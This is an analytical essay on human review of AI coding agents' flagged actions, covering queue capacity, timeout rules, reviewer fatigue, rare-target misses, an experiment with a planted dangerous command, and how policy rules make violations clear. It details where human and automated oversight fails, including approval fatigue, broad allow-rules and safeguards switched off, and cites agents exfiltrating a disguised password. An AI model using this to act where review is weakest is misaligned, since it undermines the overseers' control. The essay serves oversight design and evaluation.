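The number of flags arriving each hour is the number of agents times the flags each one causes per hour. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour, nearly all of them acceptable, and a person reviews every flag in 2 minutes. With the 8.5% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for the first stage of auto mode, each agent causes 8.5 false alarms an hour, so one reviewer can keep up with three agents but not four. With the 0.4% rate of both stages together, one reviewer can keep up with just under 75. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example for large fleets, in which a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million acceptable actions. At 2 minutes each, those would take 333 hours to review.

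Agents with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in their accuracy without help. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. If the lower figure kept a reviewer busy 70% of the time, the higher one would raise that to about 93%, and in the simple model decisions would take four times as long.

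Robotics researchers met this problem earlier. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called the number of robots that one person can operate at once "fan-out". It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and on the interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it going again:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

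An agent that works for 10 minutes between flags and needs 2 minutes of review has a fan-out of 6, meaning six agents would fill the reviewer's time exactly if their flags came one after another. Flags arrive unevenly, so agents sometimes wait for review and the reviewer is sometimes idle. If working and review times vary randomly, as in the simple model, six agents under holding review get through about as much work as four that never stop. Twelve agents get through about as much as five, and each flag waits about 14 minutes for a decision. Adding more agents can't raise output above that of five nonstop agents, because the reviewer can make 30 decisions an hour and each releases 10 minutes of work.

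Holding review at least limits the queue, because an agent that is waiting for review cannot cause another flag. In non-holding review, if twelve agents each caused a flag every 10 minutes, a reviewer who can handle 30 flags an hour would receive 72. The backlog would grow by 42 flags an hour, and the flagged actions would take effect in the meantime.

The comparison with robots has limits. Fan-out describes an operator restoring the performance of robots that mostly just work less well when neglected, but a neglected agent may do something irreversible. An operator also tends to know what each robot is for, whereas a reviewer may first learn of an agent's task from the flag. For agents that run for hours or days, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the supervisor's attention as the scarce resource and calls for explicit criteria for when an agent should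 pause and ask.

### What to do with the excess

When reviewers cannot keep up, the operator has to choose what happens to the remaining flags. The table compares six choices for the shift with 40 flags an hour. In this hypothetical example, 16 of the 320 flags concern harmful actions, the reviewer judges correctly, and a timeout applies to any flag that nobody has opened after 10 minutes.

| Rule | Result over eight hours | Who bears the cost |
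|---|---|---|
| Let the flags wait | 80 flags undecided at the end of the shift | In holding review, users whose agents stand idle; in non-holding review, anyone the actions harm |
| Refuse on timeout | About 90 actions stopped unread, some 85 of them acceptable | Users whose acceptable work is blocked |
| Approve on timeout | About 90 actions go ahead unread, 4 or 5 of them harmful | Anyone those actions harm |
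| Review a random two in three and approve the rest | About 107 actions go ahead unread, 5 of them harmful; the others take 18 minutes each | Anyone those actions harm |
| Add a second reviewer | Mean wait of 1.6 minutes | The operator, who pays two people to be busy two-thirds of the time |
| Slow the agents by a third | 26.7 flags an hour, which take 18 minutes each | Users and the operator, who get less work done |

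Flags are often left waiting when nobody has chosen a rule for handling them. Guidance from Amazon Web Services, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, lists approval without a timeout as a common mistake, because agents stall indefinitely when no reviewer is available. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. Passing the request on helps only if the second reviewer has time for it.

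*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, requires the system to refuse an action if no reviewer decides in time. In its worked example, a company holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and refuses it if no manager has decided by then. The paper argues that approving by default when reviewers are unavailable makes the review requirement meaningless under load. This argument is strong for irreversible actions, but the operator needs a different rule for actions where refusal itself does damage.

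A timeout also shortens the queue, because expired flags leave it. Under the simple model's assumptions, a 10-minute limit on the wait would expire about 2% of flags when they arrive at 15 an hour, 11% at 27 and 28% at 40. At 40 an hour, at least 25% would expire however long the limit, because the reviewer can settle only 30 an hour. Requests refused by timeout may also return as new flagged attempts. If half of them did, arrivals would climb from 40 an hour towards 50, with 20 of them timing out.

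Approving a random sample unread lets through about as much harm as approving on timeout, but it spares the agent a 10-minute wait. An operator can do better than chance by sending the reviewer the flags with the highest risk scores, if the scores are informative. Raising the monitor's threshold has a similar effect, since fewer actions then reach a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its error tolerance until reviewers can handle the number of cases it refers to them. With 1,000 actions an hour and one reviewer who can handle 30, the monitor can flag at most 3% of actions, and that limit determines its miss rate, whether or not the rate is acceptable.

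Operators can also get agents to trigger fewer flags, for instance by telling them the rules in advance so that they don't propose actions a reviewer would refuse. *SARC* claims that a deployment with a saturated queue gains more from halving its flags in this way than from adding staff. By the calculation above, however, adding a reviewer shortens waits more. If 40 flags an hour are halved, they wait an average of 4 minutes for a single reviewer, compared with 1.6 minutes when two reviewers share the original load, though halving the flags may still cost less.

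Many companies limit the review load by restricting how long agents run without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This keeps review manageable but gives up much of the benefit of an agent that can work alone.

### What human review costs

Adding reviewers is the only choice in the table that avoids both long delays and unread flags, but it means paying for more human oversight. Using July 2026 prices, McKinsey's article *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, often make up only 20 to 25%.

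The percentages leave out fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total is smaller. They are also McKinsey's estimates for one kind of work, and the share would be lower for writing code, which uses far more tokens. For opening bank accounts for new customers, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs, and still estimates a total cost of $10 to $30 per customer, down from $50 to $150.

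If the estimate is right, halving the price of tokens would cut the variable cost by at most an eighth, while halving the review time would cut it by more than a third. That gives a company a financial reason to write clearer policies, but an equally strong reason to hurry its reviewers or send them less to review.

### Oversight saturation and switched-off approvals

Queueing formulas assume a fixed mean review time, but reviewers under pressure can shorten it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* predicts that when every action gets the same review and human capacity stays fixed, output will grow until reviewers skim, queues stall or teams weaken the check. Skimming hides the overload because the queue still looks healthy. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each flag instead of 2 minutes can clear 40 an hour at a utilisation of 22%.

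*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this condition oversight saturation, in which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow and human scrutiny becomes hollow. The problem grows with the number of agents and can go unnoticed for a long time before a visible failure. The report bases this account on established research into automation and fatigue, and does not measure how common saturation is among companies that use agents.

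The main proposed remedy is a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Operators would detect overload by tracking how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often reviewers catch errors planted as a test. Waiting times alone would not show that a reviewer was spending only 20 seconds on each flag.

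Reviewing less can be a reasoned choice as well as a lapse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one item delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to minimise total losses checks fewer items as the queue grows. In one example, when risky items become more common, the level of perceived risk below which the reviewer checks nothing rises from about 11% to 33%. Attention may also decline as the number of requests grows. Using a simulation that assumes this, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) finds that sending every action to a person lets more dangerous actions through than sending about two-thirds of all actions.

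Programmers who approve their own agent's actions can also stop the requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. It is unclear from the announcement whether these two percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. If they refer only to those with a rule, about 24% of active users have a rule that broad.

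According to the same data, 62% of users had at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The 62% includes people who did so only once, so the 25% is the better guide to how much work ran without approval.

The figures come from the announcement that made automated checks the default, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval was failing. But its competitor OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users let the company's coding agent, Codex, run every command that begins with the word "python". One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards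 off. Users had reason to want fewer prompts, since in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted them for approval.

Like approval on timeout, a broad allow-rule lets actions run without review, but with no wait at all. It permanently removes whole classes of action from the queue, including dangerous ones the user never had in mind when writing it. The user saves time, but the harm from a leak or a deleted database may fall on an employer or on customers. A company can limit this by taking the choice away from individual users. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, suspends allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so those commands still go through the automated check. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

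## How repetition and rarity affect a reviewer's attention

A user who keeps approval prompts switched on can still click through them without reading, and a reviewer with no backlog can still approve flags after only skimming them. The attention premise holds only if the person examines a flagged action closely enough to notice what is wrong with it. This is difficult partly because most flagged actions have nothing wrong with them, even when the monitor is accurate.

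### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 break a rule. A monitor with a miss rate of 10% flags 90 of those violations. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the other 99,900 actions. The reviewer receives 1,089 flags, and only 90 of them, or 8.3%, mark actual violations.

In general, if a share π of all actions are violations, m is the monitor's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

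π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

The false-alarm rate applies to about a thousand times as many cases as there are violations, so it affects the result far more than the miss rate does.

| Case | Flags | Real violations among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,089 | 90 | 8.3% |
| The monitor misses nothing | 1,099 | 100 | 9.1% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 190 | 90 | 47% |
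| The agents break a rule only 10 times | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |

The last row describes a better-behaved agent. The reviewer still has about a thousand flags to read, but now fewer than one in a hundred is real.

If the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage check applied to these 100,000 actions, about 1% of the flags from the first stage alone would be real, compared with about 19% of those that remain after both stages. (The miss rates come from artificial attempts to send data out, so this is only a rough guide.)

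At 2 minutes per flag, the 1,089 flags in the original example take about 36 hours to review, 33 of them spent on false alarms. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 92% of the time but would stop no violations. Careful reading takes about 24 minutes for each real violation flagged. A reviewer under pressure to finish other work has a reason to read less.

### Attention during a long watch

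During the Second World War, British airmen searched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the National Academies book *Workload Transition*, describes his "Clock Test", in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later studies, at least half of the final loss came within the first 15 minutes.

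Mackworth also tested ways to prevent this decline, known as the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else, from the observer's criterion, the amount of evidence needed before reporting a target. For a reviewer, reporting a target means refusing an action. The usual measure of sensitivity is

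d′ = z(share of targets reported) − z(share of non-targets reported),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers set a stricter criterion as time passed but stayed just as sensitive. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity itself fell. Klein and Feltmate also discuss a third explanation, that observers stop attending to the display for part of the time. This would produce fewer reports of every kind, and in the data it would look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

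That explanation fits a person who clicks through prompts. A hypothetical reviewer who refuses 80% of dangerous actions and 10% of acceptable ones when reading them has a d′ of 2.1. If the reviewer reads only one request in four and approves the rest, the refusal rates drop to 20% and 2.5%, and d′ drops to 1.1. Sensitivity appears to have roughly halved, although the reviewer judges the requests they read as well as before. Training this person to recognise danger would achieve little, because even with perfect judgement they would catch only the quarter of dangerous actions that they read.

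A flag stays on the screen until somebody answers it, whereas the double step in Mackworth's task was over in a moment. The decline also varies with the task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once and showed little or no decline over several hours, though they still missed signals. The half-hour figure is therefore a poor basis for setting the length of a reviewer's shift.

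### Rare targets and reliable machines

Rarity causes misses even when people haven't been watching for long. Untrained people searching a display for a target that is present 10% of the time or less can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which draws on 2005 experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues and on later work. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners, so professional experience does not remove the problem.

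The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, they inspect less of the display before answering that the target is absent, which makes them faster and less accurate. A reviewer might likewise read the first half of a long command, recognise a familiar operation and approve it. In the example with 1,089 flags, 8.3% are real, which is within the range where the visual search experiments found many misses. The 40% figure does not apply to reviewers, because searching for an object in a picture is different from judging what a command would do.

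People also check less when a machine has worked well in the past. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) wrote the standard review of this effect, called complacency. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the evidence that people monitor a system less when it performs reliably, and that apparent success leads them to defer to the system instead of looking for independent evidence. One interviewee described examining an AI system's work at first, then handing the task over once it seemed to be doing a good job.

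Experience with both the agent and the monitor encourages a reviewer to approve flagged actions. The agent usually proposes something acceptable, so the reviewer comes to trust it. Most of the actions the monitor flags are harmless, so the reviewer also learns to take its flags lightly. Either experience can lead to approval fatigue, because each approval that has no bad consequence makes the next one easier.

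Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users who approve their own agent's actions are trying to get their own work done while also judging whether each step is safe. Each approval prompt interrupts that work, and approving the action is the quickest way to get back to it.

### A test with one dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command during routine approvals. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment that contained none of their own code or projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only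 the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only 6 of the commands that the testers stopped.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
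| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both a tester and the automated reviewer, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the automated reviewer alone. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise, so a person adds less protection as a second reviewer than you would expect from the testers' overall rate of 13.6%.

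The testers' performance also fell with repetition. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

Approval fatigue could explain this result, but so could differences between the testers. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, since a tester who reads every prompt gets through fewer of them. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of repetition and rarity, because testers who saw the command later had also just seen a longer run of harmless ones.

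Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have cared little about the outcome, because they had no data to lose and could reasonably assume that a command in a test environment would hurt nobody. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. A programmer with a real database might be more careful than Anthropic's testers. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was assessing them, and most programmers at work do not have that to keep them alert.

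Anthropic's commercial interest matters here too, since it was testing its own product. Chance is a minor concern with 1,053 testers, as the 95% confidence interval for the human rate runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. It is more serious that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the same test, because a check that refused every command would also have stopped all 1,053. The automated reviewer probably wasn't blocking indiscriminately, since its false-alarm rate on employees' real tool calls was 0.4%, but those were different commands.

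The testers' refusal rate for ordinary prompts is also missing. If it was 3%, as it is for Claude Code's users, the testers were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as an ordinary one, which would mean that some of them were reading the prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users did have something at stake. The company's safety pipeline had already flagged all of these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different or riskier work.

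If reviewers in the opening example stopped 13.6% of the real violations they saw, they would stop about 12 of the 90. About 88 of the 100 violations would then take effect, including the 10 that the monitor missed. At the 5% rate, about 95 would take effect.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. This may be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it.

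Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts should be refused. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, about one of the prompts that should be refused.

Let q be the share of prompts that deserve a refusal, r the share of those that the user approves anyway, and g the share of acceptable requests that the user refuses. Then

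approval rate = 1 − q(1 − r) − (1 − q)g.

The approval rate depends on three unknowns: the share of prompts that deserve a refusal, how often the user refuses those, and how often the user refuses acceptable ones. If only one prompt in a thousand deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, and a user who approves 97% is refusing a lot of acceptable work. If 8.3% deserve a refusal, as among the flags in the opening example, a user who approves 97% lets through at least 64% of the bad ones. People also refuse commands for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another way to do the task.

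Planted test cases remove much of the uncertainty because the operator knows that each one should be refused. The share a reviewer approves is therefore a direct estimate of r. To estimate g, someone must also recheck a sample of the refusals.

Measuring how often one reviewer stops dangerous commands takes many planted cases. With 50, the margin of error for a reviewer who stops half is about 14 percentage points either way. If one prompt in 50 is planted, the reviewer has to answer 2,500 prompts to see that many. Anthropic planted one case for each of 1,053 people, so it could measure the group well but not any one reviewer with useful precision. The planted cases also have to resemble real ones. Anthropic's were clearly dangerous, and people would probably stop fewer commands whose danger was less obvious.

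### Errors that pass the visible checks

A reviewer can check actively and still miss the problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment, 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a silent defect that the supplied checks did not detect. In the other two, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

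Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues give no comparable rate for visible failures, saying only that participants readily identified them. Comparing the two rates would be uneven anyway, because nobody could finish a task until its checks passed.

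Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required checks, but many of these efforts could not have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in 5 of those they did not recognise what it meant.

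Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of the difference must be the time the repair took, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have resolved the remaining defects. The share of defects resolved ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and across the whole experiment participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The idea that alertness fades quickly is therefore plausible, but it needs a larger study.

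These participants reviewed finished code, which takes minutes, whereas a permission prompt may take seconds. But a prompt can also have a silent defect, such as a routine command that triggers a harmful script. The reviewer could wrongly approve that command even when the log shows that they opened the flag, read the command and ran a check.

### When more review lets more danger through

If attention declines with use, each flag sent to a reviewer has a cost for the flags that follow. The simulation by Turan, in which sending everything to a person proved worse than sending about two-thirds, works out the consequences. It gives the reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, as

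R(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of actions the person has already reviewed, and C is the number they can review before they begin to tire. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%, after 65 reviews, and stays there.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed approval or blocking in the author's own judgement. A monitor gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. The results for C = 25 were:

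| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|
| 64% (the best setting) | 42% |
| 100% | 57% |

A monitor that sends the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones through without review, but if it sends all 125, the reviewer handles nearly half of them at the minimum reliability of 20%. Reviewing a harmless action has no benefit, and until reliability reaches that minimum, each one reviewed lowers the chance of stopping each later dangerous action by 2 percentage points.

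In this model, reviewing more actions does harm when the extra ones come before the others. An extra action reviewed last can only help, because the reviewer always has at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action. An operator could therefore avoid much of the loss by having the reviewer take the riskiest actions first, provided that the others can wait.

Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. The curve starts at perfect reliability and allows no recovery after a rest. Anthropic's testers also lost most of their reliability after 50 prompts, but their reliability started at about 17%. The set of actions is also unusual because two-thirds of them are dangerous and many were chosen to be difficult. The simulation gives a reason to suspect that an operator can ask for too many approvals, but it can't be used to determine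 the limit.

### Remedies for inattention

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies drawn from research on automation and human–computer interaction. Their position paper contains no experiments, so the evidence for each remedy has to come from other studies, most of them about simpler tasks.

Breaks have been studied the longest, going back to Mackworth. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks. But a reviewer who alternated half an hour of work with half an hour of rest could handle only half as many flags in a day, so the operator would need twice the staff to keep the queue from growing. Breaks also do not address the low rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands when they were fresh.

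Planted errors can train reviewers as well as measure them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The best support for using them as training comes from visual search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only one worked. The successful method interrupted normal trials with bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had answered correctly. Adding 100 planted violations to the 1,089 flags in the opening example would have a similar but milder effect, raising the share of flags that deserve a refusal from 8.3% to 16%.

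The bursts also increased false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that with the bursts reviewers stopped 80% of real violations instead of 60%, and refused 6% of acceptable flagged actions instead of 2%. Among the 1,089 flags, they would then stop 18 more violations and block about 40 more acceptable actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a violation does.

Feedback may help reviewers of AI agents too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the other three. The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51%, and they aimed their checks better without checking more often. But all participants received the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

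Other remedies add friction, a deliberate step that makes approval slower or more thoughtful. A system could ask reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption their approval rests on. A simple delay is less promising, because forcing people to respond more slowly was among the six methods that failed in the visual-search experiments. Having two people search together also failed, so a second approver may add less protection than an operator expects. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and users who dislike a prompt can often switch it off.

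In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together, which reduces the number of requests. If Turan's assumption about fatigue is roughly right, fewer requests should leave more attention for each. But a large batch gives the reviewer more to search, and one harmful change among fifty acceptable ones is again a rare target. Batch review also suits only actions that someone can still undo or that can wait until the batch is complete.

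Tracking review times can reveal inattention as well as overload, for instance if the times shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or don't rise when the actions become more complex. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to it. A reviewer who knows about the tracking can leave a flag open for a minute before approving it unread.

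Mitchell and colleagues also propose removing targets for the volume of work and rewarding careful scrutiny. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offers some experimental support for this. Its participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried different rewards than when all carried the same reward. Rarity still had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

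Finally, they recommend that the reviewer of an action not be someone who benefits from its approval. This rules out the most common arrangement for coding agents, in which programmers approve the commands of agents working for them. An independent reviewer would have less reason to rush the task, but would also know less about what the programmer asked for and meant.

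## What makes a policy violation clear

A reviewer with plenty of time who reads every flag carefully may still be unable to tell whether the policy allows an action. The clarity premise holds only if the policy and the facts in the flag settle the verdict. An action is a clear violation if it passes three tests:

1. A stated rule names the kind of act.
2. The flag shows every fact on which the rule depends.
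3. No permission that the reviewer cannot see could change the verdict.

The Gist case passes all three. The rule specifies the act, and the flag shows the destination and the user's messages. Whether the user privately wanted the script published makes no difference, because the rule requires the user to have named the service.

A rule can remove the problem of unseen permission by forbidding an act regardless of what the user wants, or by requiring express permission. The branch deletion was ambiguous because the user might have permitted it by implication. Anthropic gives its automated reviewer a stricter rule, under which anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion. Under that rule the deletion is clearly a violation, even though nobody yet knows whether the user wanted the branches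 gone. A company can therefore make an ambiguous flag clear by changing its policy, but it will then block some deletions that users wanted.

### Clear is not the same as serious, easy to detect or wrong

None of these other properties is necessary or sufficient for an action to be a clear violation.

| Property | A clear violation without it | An action that has it but is not a clear violation |
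|---|---|---|
| Serious | An agent publishes a harmless test script on a site the user never named | An agent deletes shared branches, and the policy accepts implied permission |
| Easy to detect | An agent sends out a password in disguised form inside a web address | An agent overwrites the history of a shared branch after a request that may have covered it |
| Wrong | An agent skips a safety check that turns out to be broken, and no harm follows | An agent runs the exact migration command the user gave, which also deletes three tables |

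Anthropic graded real sessions for harm on two scales, one for severity and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A reviewer needs both, because a severity score shows how much is at stake but not how long it will take to find out whether the user agreed to the action. In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, its automated reviewer had recognised the danger but misread what the user had permitted.

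### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards.

For an agent, "do not overwrite the history of a shared branch" is a rule, while "do not disrupt your colleagues' work" is a standard. To apply the standard, the reviewer has to decide what counts as disruption before deciding whether the agent's action caused any.

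Kaplow's argument for choosing between them is about cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out in advance how the law should treat each kind of conduct. Standards usually cost more to apply, because everyone who consults one has to do that work again. Suppose a rule takes F₁ hours to write and a₁ hours to apply to one case, and a standard takes F₂ and a₂. Over n cases, the rule takes less time in total if

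n > (F₁ − F₂) / (a₂ − a₁).

Suppose a company needs 20 hours to write and test a rule about deleting branches, but only 1 hour to write a standard. A reviewer applies the rule in 1 minute and the standard in 20. The rule takes 19 hours longer to write and saves 19 minutes per flag, so the company recovers the extra time after 60 flags. The queue in the earlier example receives 15 flags an hour, one in ten of them ambiguous. It would reach 60 flags in 40 hours of work if every ambiguous flag raised this same question. If the question came up only twice a year, it would take 30 years.

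Frequent actions therefore deserve rules, and many rare ones can be left to judgement. But the calculation counts only working time, so it leaves out the harm from a wrong or late decision. Wiping a production database, the one that serves real customers, may deserve a rule even if no agent ever tries it, because a reviewer might have only seconds to decide. An action that is rare in each company may also be common across all users of a product, which makes it worthwhile for the developer to write one rule for all of them.

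Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule because they can more easily find out what it requires before they act. Telling agents the rules in advance can reduce flags for the same reason, but only if the agents follow the rules and read them as their author meant.

### Unclear cases at the edge of every rule

Precise wording does not settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart argued that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic cannot settle whether the word applies to a case in the penumbra, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding.

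The word "production" in rules for agents has clear cases and unclear ones. A database that serves paying customers is clearly production, but a test database that one customer happens to be using is harder to classify. Until the operator names the systems that matter, Anthropic's default treats any machine whose name contains "prod" or "production" as sensitive. Read literally, this rule covers a practice machine called "product-demo" and leaves out a live database called "customers". A list of actual machines would be clearer than either the word or the name test, as long as someone kept it up to date.

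Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought the problem extended beyond borderline cases. He imagined people wanting to put a working truck in the park as a war memorial. Fuller held that nobody could know whether the rule covered the truck without considering the rule's purpose. As Schauer (2008) explains, the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, so the example challenges the idea that words alone settle even the core cases.

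Fuller's objection matters when a reviewer sees a harmless action that matches a block rule word for word. The three tests can show that the rule covers the action, but not that it should. A policy can reduce disputes by stating whether reviewers may depart from a rule's wording when the rule's purpose plainly doesn't apply. Allowing this gives reviewers flexibility, but it also opens every rule match to argument.

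### Three hard cases

An agent uploads code to a repository, an online store for a project's files, with a command called a push. A push that is routine when the repository is private can be a leak when it is public. The command may give only a short nickname for the destination, and a reviewer who sees nothing else then can't tell whether the repository is public, which the rule depends on. By August 2026, Anthropic's automated check looked at whether the destination was public, private or trusted before the push ran.

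That lookup may still need a default for missing information. According to Anthropic's configuration reference, the automated reviewer treats a repository as private unless its host and name indicate otherwise or there is readable evidence that it is public, such as a message from the user. If the agent looks this up and the result appears only in the tool's output, it doesn't count, because the reviewer doesn't read that output. This default always gives a definite verdict, but the verdict is wrong when a repository is public and nothing the reviewer can read shows it.

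A violation can be clear even when the reviewer does not know who can read the repository. The same policy allows confidential code in a private repository but prohibits passwords in any repository, public or private, so a push that contains a password is a clear violation in either case.

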